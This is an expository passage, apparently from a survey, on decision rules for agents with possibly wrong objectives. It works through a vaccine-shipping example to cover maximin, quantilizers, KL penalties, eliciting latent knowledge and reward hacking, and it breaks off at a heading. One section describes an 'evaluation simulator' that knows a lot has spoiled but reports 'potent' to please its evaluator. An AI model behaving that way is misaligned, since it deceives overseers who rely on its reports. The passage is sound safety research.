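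This reply works only if the fire is a separate hypothesis with its own weight. If the agent puts "no fire" and "fire" into the same credal set, shipping, splitting and replacing all have a worst case of 0, so a pointless act worth 1 in either case would beat them. Infra-Bayesianism does not specify which uncertainties get a weight and which stay open, so designers must decide. Aryal and colleagues left open whether the world was safe or risky, which is why their agent was so cautious in safe worlds.

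Kosoy's first argument for taking the worst case within a hypothesis, rather than the best case, an average or the largest regret, is that only the worst case gives a guarantee. If a hypothesis is true and the class is learnable, the agent eventually earns at least the value that the hypothesis guarantees.

Kosoy argues that minimax regret reduces to maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In the vaccine example, the agent stores one affine measure for a potent lot, with an offset of 0, and one for a spoiled lot, with an offset of 60. The 60 is the difference between the best result for a potent lot, 100, and the best result for a spoiled one, 40. Shipping then scores 60, the lower of 100 and 0 + 60. Splitting scores 75 and replacing scores 40. Each score is 100 minus the act's largest regret, so the agent splits, as it did under Savage's rule. The reduction shows that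 affine measures can express both maximin and minimax regret, but it gives no reason to start with offsets of zero instead of these.

Kosoy's most original argument for maximin is about learning. A decision rule makes a class of hypotheses learnable if a single family of policies comes arbitrarily close to the rule's optimum under every hypothesis in the class, as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future. Maximin does this for a broad class of finite problems in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Many other rules lack this property. For example, an agent that adds the worst case for one reward to the worst case for a different reward cannot in general learn to do well by its own standard. This is a new kind of reason for maximin, because the usual axioms for maxmin expected utility don't involve learning.

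Other rules also pass the test, so the argument does not single out maximin. Kosoy finds that any fixed weighted average of an act's best and worst cases passes, provided both use the same reward. Rules under which a larger set of possibilities never makes an act less attractive also pass, though these in effect assume that nature cooperates with the agent. Whether any other rules pass is an open problem. The choice among the passing rules can change the agent's decision. If the vaccine agent's credal set runs from 0.05 to 0.7, maximin leads it to replace the vaccine. With equal weight on the best and worst cases, shipping scores 62.5, splitting about 54.4 and replacing 40, so the agent ships.

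## Bounded rationality as a decision rule

A worst-case agent has to score every available act, often under many distributions. Bounded rationality assumes an agent that lacks the resources to do this. Some of the rules designed for such agents also limit the damage when the utility function is wrong.

### Stopping at good enough

Simon's satisficing agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first one that reaches the level. Unlike an info-gap target, this level determines when the search ends.

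Suppose the vaccine agent must choose among thousands of delivery plans, whose utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Simulating a plan reveals its utility but subtracts 2 from the agent's total. With an aspiration level of 80, the agent simulates five plans on average and ends up with one worth 90 on average, which leaves 80 after the search. With a level of 95, it ends up with a plan worth 97.5 on average, but it simulates about twenty plans and is left with only 57.5. Simulating a thousand plans to find the best would subtract 2,000.

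An aspiration level of 80 is best here, but finding it requires knowing how the utilities are distributed. Simon's agent doesn't need to know this. It raises its aspiration level when good options turn up easily and lowers it when they don't.

Satisficing saves effort, but it doesn't make an agent safe. The first plan that reaches the required utility level may have a terrible side effect that the utility function leaves out. The probability of this depends on where the agent looks for plans, which the later rules specify by starting from a base policy.

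### A price on departing from the base policy

Suppose experienced dispatchers, faced with untested lots like this one, shipped one in ten, split three in ten and replaced six in ten. These frequencies are the base policy π₀. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, study an agent that begins with such a policy and pays for every departure from it. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

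E_π[U] − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀).

Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a under the agent's world model, which is 90 for shipping, 69.5 for splitting and 40 for replacing. The number β, which is unrelated to the β in Appel and Kosoy's regret bound, sets how cheap departures are. The solution is

π\*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) × exp(βU(a)).

The derivation is the same as for the multiplier rule's worst case, except that this agent tilts its probabilities towards high utilities instead of low ones.

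| β | Ship | Split | Replace | Expected utility | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 57.2 | 55.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 71.8 | 62.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 83.0 | 70.5 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The last column shows the highest value of the objective, (1/β) × log Z. Ortega and Lee point out that this formula covers a range of attitudes. It approaches the highest utility as β grows, the average utility under the base policy as β nears zero, and the lowest utility as β becomes very negative. If β is negative and the probabilities are over states instead of actions, the formula gives the score that Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule assigns to an act.

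### Computing budget or trust

Ortega and Lee interpret β as a computing budget. The agent tries to maximise expected utility but runs out of resources partway, so its behaviour looks to an outside observer like the solution of the penalised problem. The agent itself never weighs the benefit of further thinking against the resources it would use, so it doesn't have to decide how long to spend on that comparison.

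A simple sampling method shows how β relates to effort. The agent draws an action from the base policy and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − 90)), where 90 is the highest utility any action has. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The accepted actions follow π\* exactly. The agent doesn't have to list all its options, but it must know the upper limit on utility. On average it needs 1.4 draws at β = 0.01, 3.9 at β = 0.05 and 7.0 at β = 0.1.

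The second interpretation treats β as the agent's trust in U. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) suggests that an agent can translate uncertainty about its reward function into a penalty on its policy, and that this is especially relevant when the agent has inferred its rewards from people's behaviour or stated preferences. An agent that doubts its utilities then uses a small β and stays close to what the dispatchers did.

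The two interpretations imply different values of β when the agent gets a faster computer. β should rise if it represents a computational budget, but stay the same if it represents trust in the utility function, because faster hardware doesn't make that function more accurate. A designer who relies on slow hardware to keep an agent near its base policy will lose that protection when the hardware is upgraded.

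### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit on optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her motivating example, an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, ranked by utility.

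The agent takes base probability from the actions in ranked order, starting with the best, until the total reaches q, then divides each amount by q to get its choice probabilities. With q = 0.5, the vaccine agent takes all of the 0.1 for shipping, all of the 0.3 for splitting, and 0.1 of the 0.6 for replacing. Dividing by 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and an expected utility of 67.7. If several actions tie at the cutoff, the agent can share the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities, as in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

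A satisficer that draws its options from the base policy is also a quantilizer. If the vaccine agent draws actions until one meets an aspiration level of 60, it ships with probability 0.25 and splits with probability 0.75. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 chooses each action with the same probability, because the base policy meets that aspiration level 40% of the time.

The quantilizer's advantage is a bound on costs that nobody wrote into the utility function. Let c(a) be any hidden cost that is never negative. A quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its base probability, so

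Σ π(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(a) × c(a).

The agent does not need to know what the harm is. Suppose sending out untested vaccine damages public trust, with an expected harm of 50 for shipping, 10 for splitting and 0 for replacing.

| Policy | Expected utility | Hidden cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 67.7 | 16 | **51.7** |
| Base policy | 53.9 | 8 | 45.9 |

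The quantilizer's hidden cost is exactly twice the base policy's, which is the most the bound allows. (Always splitting would have netted 59.5, but the agent has no way to know that.)

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems with short proofs, including the theorem that no other rule gives a better guarantee of this kind. If a policy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does, and the whole hidden cost falls on that action, the policy's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base policy's. Any policy with the same bound must therefore take each action a with probability at most π₀(a)/q. A policy gets the most utility within those limits by giving each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities sum to 1.

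A KL-penalised agent's hidden cost is also bounded, but the agent gets less expected utility than a quantilizer with the same bound. At β = 0.05, the vaccine agent ships 3.9 times as often as the dispatchers did, so its hidden cost can be up to 3.9 times theirs. Its expected utility is 71.8, while a quantilizer with the same bound would get 77.5.

To choose q, the designer needs a limit k on the base policy's expected hidden cost. The guaranteed result is then the quantilizer's expected utility minus k/q. With k = 8, the best choice is q = 0.4, which guarantees 54.6. The same q is best for any k between about 2 and 14. For smaller k the agent should simply ship, and for larger k it should copy the dispatchers.

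An easy way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw n actions from the base policy and take the best. This makes no action more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy, so hidden harm is at most n times the base policy's. With n = 2, the vaccine agent has an expected utility of 62.8, somewhat less than that of the quantilizer with the same bound. For a q of one in a billion, however, drawing enough samples is impractical, and the agent would have to search for good actions while preserving their relative probabilities under the base policy. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

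### When the cost bound is empty

The bound is relative to the base policy, so it gives little protection if that policy is dangerous. Suppose one in 10,000 of the policy's actions is disastrous, and those actions rank highest under the utility function. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then causes a disaster 1% of the time, and one with q = 0.0001 always does.

The bound also fails if the utility function leaves out benefits as well as costs. Suppose replacing the lot has a hidden benefit of 100 and shipping it has a hidden cost of 600. Under the base policy these cancel, since 0.6 × 100 = 0.1 × 600, so the dispatchers' record looks harmless. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 replaces less often and ships more often, and loses 100 on average. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to this case. If the hidden reward of an action is never above c, and its average under the base policy is at least −k, the quantilizer's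 result is at least

E_π[U] − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q.

With k = 0, c = 100 and q = 0.5, the formula allows a loss of 100. If the hidden reward has no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee.

Carey also shows that quantilizing isn't the best choice under other assumptions. If hidden rewards have a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes either from maximising utility or from copying the base policy. If they have no limits in either direction, only copying has a guarantee. So the designer must know something about the errors in the utility function before choosing the rule. In Carey's three small simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than agents that maximised a proxy reward. But any quantilizer that did better than plain imitation did so in only one task, which was not the one the theorem applied to.

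The designer usually has only a sample of the base policy's behaviour. One of Carey's tasks had 380 recorded games, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 had fewer than four games to learn from.

Repeated choices weaken the bound further. Suppose the vaccine agent handles ten lots and quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.5. Harm that adds up from lot to lot stays within twice the base policy's. But a scandal that happens only if the agent ships all ten untested is 1,024 times as likely as under the base policy, because the factor of 2 multiplies across the lots. The agent could restore the factor of 2 by quantilizing over plans for all ten lots, but it would then have to rank whole plans and would gain less utility from each lot.

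### An adversary that alters the rewards

A quantilizer's guarantee holds for any non-negative hidden cost. A KL penalty protects an agent against a different class of errors, which Ortega and Lee identified by rewriting the agent's objective as a game.

Imagine an adversary that sees the agent's policy, but not the action it will draw, and subtracts an amount C(a) from the utility of each action. C(a) can be negative, in which case the adversary raises the utility. The adversary has to pay the agent a price that rises exponentially with each C(a), so the agent receives

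Σ π(a) × (U(a) − C(a)) + (1/β) × ( Σ π₀(a) × exp(βC(a)) − 1 ).

Raising C(a) by a small amount takes π(a) times that amount from the agent, and adds π₀(a) × exp(βC(a)) times that amount to the price. The adversary does best where the two are equal, which gives

C\*(a) = (1/β) × log( π(a) / π₀(a) ).

With these alterations, Σ π₀(a) × exp(βC\*(a)) is just the sum of the agent's own probabilities, which is 1, so the total price is zero. What remains is E_π[U] minus the average of C\*, and that average is (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀). The agent therefore receives exactly the KL-penalised objective. Maximising that objective and playing this game are the same problem. (Ortega and Lee scale the price slightly differently, which adds the same constant to every alteration.)

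The alterations for the vaccine agent at β = 0.05 are as follows.

| Action | Policy / base policy | Utility | Change by the adversary | Altered utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 3.89 | 90 | −27.2 | 62.8 |
| Split | 1.40 | 69.5 | −6.7 | 62.8 |
| Replace | 0.32 | 40 | +22.8 | 62.8 |

The adversary lowers the utility of the actions the agent takes more often than the dispatchers did and raises the utility of replacing, which the agent does less often. This increase helps the agent only 19% of the time, and it allows the adversary to make the other reductions. Afterwards every action is worth 62.8, so the agent is indifferent among them. Ortega and Lee connect this to a property of Nash equilibrium, in which each player's mixed strategy leaves the other players indifferent among their own choices.

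The game also explains why the agent randomises. Spreading its choices over the three actions protects it against an adversary that moves second. If the agent always shipped, the adversary could reduce the utility of shipping by 46, leaving the agent with 43.9.

The equivalence is mathematical and does not show that real errors behave like this adversary. Ortega and Lee remark that for any policy one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. Whether the penalty is a good rule therefore depends on which reward changes it covers and how likely they are.

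### Which changes the penalty covers

Brekelmans and colleagues, who include Ortega, describe these changes exactly. Under a KL penalty, the adversary may make any set of alterations for which

Σ π₀(a) × exp(βC(a)) ≤ 1.

For every change within this set, the agent's expected reward is at least E_π[U] − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀). The following table gives this guarantee for four policies at β = 0.05.

| Policy | Expected utility | Guaranteed under covered changes |
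|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 90 | 43.9 |
| KL-penalised | 71.8 | **62.8** |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 67.7 | 61.0 |
| Base policy | 53.9 | 53.9 |

A smaller β allows the adversary larger changes, so the agent is protected against more, but the value it can guarantee is lower.

The same analysis applies to tasks with many steps if U(a) becomes the value of taking action a now and following the agent's policy afterwards. For the best penalised policy, the adversary's worst alteration to an action's reward is the amount by which the action's value exceeds the value of the state. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid that gets 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 whenever it steps in water. Just left of the pill, the worst adversary reduces the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. An agent with a strong penalty hedges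 by sometimes moving up or down, while one with a weak penalty almost always heads straight for the pill.

Brekelmans and colleagues also correct a puzzling result about entropy bonuses, which pay an agent for acting randomly. An entropy bonus leads to the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform base policy. But deriving the adversary from the bonus alone gives a worst-case reduction in reward of (1/β) × log π(a), which is never positive, so the adversary can only raise rewards. An earlier paper by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine argued on this basis that a larger bonus might make an agent less robust. When Brekelmans and colleagues put the uniform base policy back into the formula, some rewards fall and others rise, and a stronger penalty gives more protection. The two descriptions lead to identical behavior and differ only in their robustness guarantees.

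Brekelmans and colleagues replace KL with α-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL as the case α = 1. At α = 2, an action's probability rises linearly with its utility instead of exponentially, and can reach zero. With β = 0.1, the vaccine agent ships with probability 0.40, splits with probability 0.60 and never replaces. The adversary then makes the agent indifferent only between the actions the agent might take.

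### Reading the hedge from behaviour

So far the designer has chosen the penalty. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, asks whether an observer can recover a penalty from the behaviour of a system that nobody designed to have one, such as a trained neural network. He treats the training sample as the observation and the trained predictor as the action. The base policy is the learner's own average behaviour over all the samples it might have received, so a learner departs from it to the extent that its sample influences the trained predictor.

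An experimenter can measure the total hedge without knowing the penalty. They multiply the loss by a factor t, rerun the learner for many values of t between 0 and 1, and average the unscaled losses of the results. For example, at β = 0.05, the vaccine agent's unscaled expected utility is 53.9 at t = 0, 57.2 at t = 0.2, and 71.8 at t = 1. Its average over the whole range of t is 62.8, which is the value the agent guarantees against the adversary.

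Ortega tested the method on simulated learners with three known penalties, and the recovered curves matched the exact ones. He also applied it to a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units and to a standard regression method. The method assumes that the learner behaves as if governed by one fixed penalty. Ortega proposes consistency checks for this assumption but has not shown that large models pass them.

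The application to learning concerns overfitting. A predictor's loss on new data equals its loss on the training sample plus a distortion caused by chance features of that sample. Ortega's certificate is the training loss plus a penalty for the learner's departures from its average behaviour. With a training loss of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.05, the certificate is 0.15, so a loss of 0.13 on new data would be within it and a loss of 0.20 would exceed it.

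The certificate holds exactly when the learner's hedge is at least as large as the distortion, averaged over what the learner actually does. But checking this requires estimating the loss on new data, which makes the certificate unnecessary as a bound on that loss. It is more useful for diagnosing why a learner failed than for guaranteeing a bound in advance.

One of Ortega's examples applies to decision rules in general. There are two equally likely situations and two actions, one matching each situation, and the agent takes the matching action 80% of the time. Suppose an error adds 1 to the loss whenever the action matches the situation and subtracts 1 whenever it doesn't. The agent's average loss then rises by 0.6. The opposite error is just as large but lowers the average loss by 0.6. The harm an error does therefore depends both on its size and on whether it raises the loss for the actions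 the agent usually takes in each situation.

### Errors outside the covered set

No term in the sum that defines the covered set can exceed 1, so no covered change lowers an action's utility by more than (1/β) × log(1/π₀(a)). This limit is high for rare actions, but a large enough error still exceeds it. Suppose a bug makes the vaccine agent assign a utility of 1,000 to a worthless action that the dispatchers took once in a million times. At β = 0.05, the limit for this action is about 276. The KL-penalised agent takes the action practically every time, because 1,000 minus a penalty of 276 is still far more than 62.8. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 uses only the ranking of the actions, so it takes this one at most twice in a million times. A penalty with α = 2 and the same β leads the agent to take it about 48 times in a million.

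Even a small error in the world model can fall outside the set. If 30% of lots spoil instead of the 10% in the nominal model, the KL-penalised agent earns 59.4, less than its guaranteed 62.8. The guarantee requires that some rewards rise when others fall, but a higher spoilage rate lowers the rewards for shipping and splitting and raises none. If 90% of lots spoil, the agent earns about 22, while the base policy earns about 33 and always replacing earns 40.

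The quantilizer's bound applies here, since an overestimate of utility counts as a hidden cost, but the bound is weak. At a spoilage rate of 90%, the base policy's hidden cost is 21.2. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer's hidden cost can be up to twice that, or 42.4, so the bound guarantees only 25.3 of the estimated utility of 67.7.

Making either agent more cautious only brings it closer to the dispatchers, who ship or split 40% of the time whatever the spoilage rate is. A worst-case rule over spoilage rates would replace the lot if the rates it covered included 90%, because it accounts for spoilage harming shipping and splitting together. For tasks with many steps, Brekelmans and colleagues cite work by Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor, in which protecting against wrong transition probabilities requires penalizing the agent's value estimates as well as its policy.

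Neither agent can take an action that the base policy never takes. If the dispatchers never sent a vaccine lot around the faulty depot, neither agent will, even if its model correctly predicts that the detour would save the vaccine.

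## Objectives that depend on what nobody observes

A bounded-rational agent stays close to its base policy in case its utility function is wrong, but it never considers what the right one might be. If the objective depends on a latent variable, the agent may never be able to identify the right one from data, because two very different objectives can fit all the feedback it will ever get.

### Two objectives with the same record

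Suppose each lot of vaccine travels with a temperature logger, and the clinics score every delivery by the logger's reading. While the loggers work, lots with a good reading are potent and lots with a bad one have spoiled. The agent could learn either "deliver potent doses" or "deliver doses with a good reading" from these scores.

Then one logger gets stuck on "cold", so its reading looks good whatever happens to the vaccine. Its lot passed through the faulty depot in a hot week, and the agent knows from the route and the weather that 90% of such lots spoil.

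| Act | Expected utility if the objective is potent doses | Expected utility if the objective is good readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | 10 | **100** |
| Split | 25.5 | 75 |
| Replace | **40** | 40 |

An agent should replace the lot if it wants potent doses and ship it if it wants good readings. The clinics' scores depend only on the reading, so they can't show which of these the agent should want.

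One could treat the objective as another unknown fact and give it a probability. If w is the probability that the objective is potent doses, shipping is worth 10w + 100(1 − w). The agent ships until w reaches about 0.62, splits from there to 0.71, and replaces above that. The calculation resembles the one for an unknown spoilage rate, but the agent could learn a spoilage rate from test results. The two objectives predict the same scores, so Bayes's rule leaves w unchanged no matter how many lots the agent sees.

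Testing the vaccine would reveal its state but not the agent's objective. With a free and perfect test, an agent that wants potent doses would ship the one lot in ten that is still good and replace the others, which raises its expected utility from 40 to 46. An agent that wants good readings would ship regardless of the result, so it gains nothing from the test. An agent that is unsure of its objective is therefore also unsure which information is worth getting.

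Averaging over objectives has another weakness. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so 100 under one objective may not be worth the same as 100 under the other. Doubling every number in the last column would not change what an agent with that objective does, but it would raise the value of w at which the undecided agent stops shipping from 0.62 to 0.76.

*A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026) raises the same problem for agents that choose their own goals and decide when they have achieved them. An agent that sees only part of the world generally can't check whether it has met a goal, so it needs a model that estimates this. Training that model on its own estimates provides no learning signal. The model needs an independent target, such as a label from the environment, an observable sign of success, or an inference about the hidden state, which is the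 only one of these available to the vaccine agent.

### When the terms of an objective lose their meaning

So far, the agent's model has contained potent and spoiled lots. In 2011 Peter de Blanc described "ontological crises", in which an agent replaces its model with a better one that lacks the things its utility function refers to. Suppose the vaccine agent learns some immunology, and its new model describes each lot only by its concentration of intact antigen, which falls with time and heat. The agent no longer knows which lots have a utility of 100 and which have a utility of 0.

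De Blanc explored translating the old model's states into the new model using the mapping that makes the two models' predictions agree best. In the vaccine agent's old model, 10% of lots go from potent to spoiled on an ordinary journey, so the best match sets the cutoff for "spoiled" at the concentration that 10% of lots fall below. But a dose protects people only above a certain concentration, and the agent has no reason to think that this concentration is the same as the cutoff. So although the translation preserves the agent's predictions, the translated objective may no longer track whether doses protect people.

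In 2020, John Wentworth described a related difficulty he called the pointers problem. People's values concern latent variables in their own models of the world, such as whether a town is safe from a disease. A designer who wants an agent to pursue such a value must identify the matching variable in the agent's model, and there may not be one. The designer and the agent have different models from the start, whereas in an ontological crisis one agent has to translate between its old and new models.

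### Asking the agent what it knows

The clinics could also leave the decision to people and ask the agent whether a lot is potent. The agent has seen the route and the weather, so it may know more than they do. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers can't see. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally and proves a limit on what training can achieve.

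They use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables connected by arrows from causes to effects. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables are the agent's choices, and utility variables are its scores. An arrow into a decision means that the agent sees that variable before choosing. The vaccine agent's diagram would have these variables:

- the lot's potency, which depends on the route and the weather,
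- the logger's reading, which depends on the potency while the logger works,
- the agent's answer, with arrows from the reading, the route and the weather,
- the evaluator's verdict, with an arrow from the reading only, and
- the score, which is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise.

A variable is observable for a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and latent otherwise. The same distinction applies to the evaluator, and the variables that matter here are the ones latent for the evaluator. The agent can have better estimates of these variables without having more data. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams its laser measurements to a person who can't interpret them, so the drone's estimates of nearby objects are better than the person's.

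A distributional shift changes the probability distributions of some variables. An agent is defined by the policy it would follow under each shift, and it is robustly capable on a set of shifts if its policy is optimal under every shift in the set. For example, a system that answers questions about the weather might learn that a station's wind gauge has jammed and always reads zero. If its score depends on a different station's readings, a robustly capable system stops repeating the jammed reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements.

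An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their mistakes, is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules the linesmen's correct call because he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honest policies and truthful policies are the same for a capable enough agent whose observations settle the answer. They use Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's result that an agent that performs well under enough shifts must have learned a nearly correct causal model. Such a model gives the true answer a probability above one half, so the agent's best guess is right. The proof assumes that the agent's answer doesn't affect anything in the environment that the agent's score depends on.

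The vaccine agent can't be sure of the answer from its observations. When the logger is stuck, the agent's honest guess is "spoiled", which is wrong one time in ten. The agent would still score best by giving its honest guess if the clinics could reward true answers, but they can only reward answers they believe to be true.

### Why correct feedback is not enough

Suppose every logger works during training, so the evaluator's verdict is always right. The impossibility theorem compares two objectives. One rewards the agent for giving the most probable value of potency, and the other rewards it for matching the verdict. The proof has four steps:

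1. Throughout training, the most probable potency and the most probable verdict are the same, so the two objectives have the same optimal policies.
2. There is at least one shift outside training under which the evaluator makes mistakes. With a stuck logger, the honest answer is "spoiled" and the answer that matches the verdict is "potent".
3. Consider an agent that gives the best prediction of the verdict under every shift. By step 1, it is also optimal for the honest objective throughout training, so it is robustly capable there.
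4. The training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, which means that it may produce any of them, as far as the developers know. It may therefore produce this one.

Friedl and colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator. It knows that the lot has probably spoiled but answers "potent". More feedback of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would reward both agents equally. The failure is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for any two objectives that training fails to separate.

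The situation is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose some loggers are already stuck, and the agent can tell which ones from the maintenance records. The honest answer "spoiled" then scores 0 whenever the evaluator trusts a stuck logger's reading, so every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm because the honest answer can remain the best one. For example, if the evaluator presses the wrong button 5% of the time, the honest answer still scores 95% of the time.

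The word "impossibility" makes the result sound stronger than it is. The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. The paper's abstract also states that no strategy based only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty, but the theorem needs a separate assumption, that training is indifferent between agents that fit the data equally well. The last step of the proof fails without it. Real training methods do favour some of these agents over others, and nobody knows in general whether they favour honest ones.

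### Ways around the theorem

The most direct remedy is to make the latent variable observable. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed before any of them had knowingly seen it, and it stopped being latent when Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. If the clinics could test potency, a stuck logger would no longer mislead them. But this remedy works only for things somebody can measure, and Friedl and colleagues doubt that those will ever include every fact of interest.

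Developers could also vary the training conditions, for example by jamming some loggers on purpose and testing those lots in a laboratory. An agent that merely predicts a verdict from the reading would then do badly in training. However, the theorem requires only one remaining shift that fools the evaluator, such as a lot with the wrong label, so the developers would have to think of every such shift.

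Another approach is to stop being indifferent. Christiano and his coauthors, for example, considered penalising complicated agents or long computations. In the vaccine example, these penalties would favour the wrong agent, because the simulator needs only the rule "cold means potent", while the honest agent has to combine the reading with the route, the weather and the condition of the logger. A preference for simple agents helps only if the evaluator is harder to predict than the world.

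Feedback could instead depend on the agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues mention interpretability methods as future work, and the theorem doesn't cover such methods because they use more than behaviour. They seem promising, since even the simulator in the proof has a correct model of the world and so represents that the lot has probably spoiled. But it also represents the verdict, and the agent's belief about potency always agrees with the verdict in the training data. A researcher who looks for that belief using only this data may find the verdict instead. To distinguish them, the researcher would need some cases in which they differ.

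Removing the agent's goals is not enough by itself. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and is honest by design, but Friedl and colleagues think their own results also apply to such systems. Economists and statisticians have rules that reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe, but the reward can't be computed without the true outcome.

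The theorem also assumes that the developers and the agent use the same variables, so it does not address the pointers problem. If the agent's model contained only antigen concentrations, it would be unclear what would count as an honest answer about potency.

### Acting well under every objective that remains

If nobody can find out which objective is right, the agent can look for an act that does reasonably well under all the candidates. With a stuck logger, the worst case over the two objectives is 10 for shipping, 25.5 for splitting and 40 for replacing, so the agent replaces. It doesn't need to assign probabilities to the objectives, but their utility scales must be comparable. Under minimax regret it would split instead, because the largest regrets are 30 for shipping, 25 for splitting and 60 for replacing.

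The agent still needs some way to decide which objectives are candidates. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed one in 2017, called inverse reward design. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe it as a way to infer the intended objective from a proxy and the context in which the agent was trained. The agent treats the reward it was given as evidence about what the designer wanted:

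P(proxy | true objective) ∝ exp( β × U ).

Here U is the true utility an agent optimising the proxy would earn in the training environment, and β is how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. A candidate objective is therefore more likely to be the true one if optimising the proxy in training would score well on it.

This formula gives "potent doses" and "good readings" the same likelihood, because they assign the same value to everything that happens while the loggers work. The agent therefore stays uncertain about how to value the situations that the training environment never tested. It can then sample objectives from its posterior and choose the plan whose lowest score under any of them is highest. In the original demonstration, a designer wrote a simulated robot's reward without thinking of lava, and the robot went around lava when it later encountered some.

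### Rewards that are correlated with a proxy

Liu and colleagues define the candidates by how well they agree with the proxy where data exist. They build on a definition by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, who measure the correlation r between a proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy (here, a base policy) visits. Reward hacking then means that an agent optimising the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

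The agent knows the proxy, the reference policy and r, but not the true reward. It considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy and the same fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, and maximises its return under the worst of them. Fixing the mean and standard deviation also makes the rewards comparable, unlike the objectives in the average over two objectives.

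Let P be the proxy, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. If the true reward has the same scale, the worst-case return of a policy π is

r × E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) × √( χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref) − E_π[P]² ).

The occupancy measure μ_π is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair, and μ_ref is the same for the reference policy. The χ² divergence measures how far apart the two are.

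Liu and colleagues derive this formula with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument also shows why it holds. Any reward in the set has the form r × P + √(1 − r²) × N, where N is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The adversary can choose only N. If the agent changes how often it takes each action in exact proportion to the proxy, N has no effect on its average reward. The second square root measures the rest of the agent's departure from the reference policy, and the worst N lowers the reward only through that part.

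The vaccine agent with the dispatchers' base policy is an example of this. Under the dispatchers' policy, the proxy has a mean of about 53.9 and a standard deviation of about 17.9. The following figures assume that the true utility has the same mean and standard deviation under that policy, and that r is 0.7.

| Policy | Proxy utility | Worst-case true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 90 | 50.9 |
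| Always split | 69.5 | 48.8 |
| Ship 36%, split 64% | 76.9 | **70.0** |
| Dispatchers' policy | 53.9 | 53.9 |

Always shipping has the highest proxy utility but a worse guarantee than copying the dispatchers. The best mixture ships 3.6 times as often as the dispatchers did, splits 2.1 times as often and never replaces. These changes are exactly proportional to the proxy, so N can't reduce the mixture's return. The same mixture is best for every r up to about 0.95, and above that always shipping is best.

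Laidlaw and his coauthors had earlier proposed a similar method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which subtracts a multiple of the square root of χ² from the proxy return. ORPO penalises the whole departure from the reference policy, including the part that follows the proxy. Liu and colleagues' penalty leaves that part out, so it gives the exact worst case for their set of rewards.

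In a linear version, every reward in the set is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. The adversary can then change only the weights, which must not be negative. This rules out many implausible rewards and lets the designer see which feature the adversary uses to hurt a policy.

### How the worst-case policies performed

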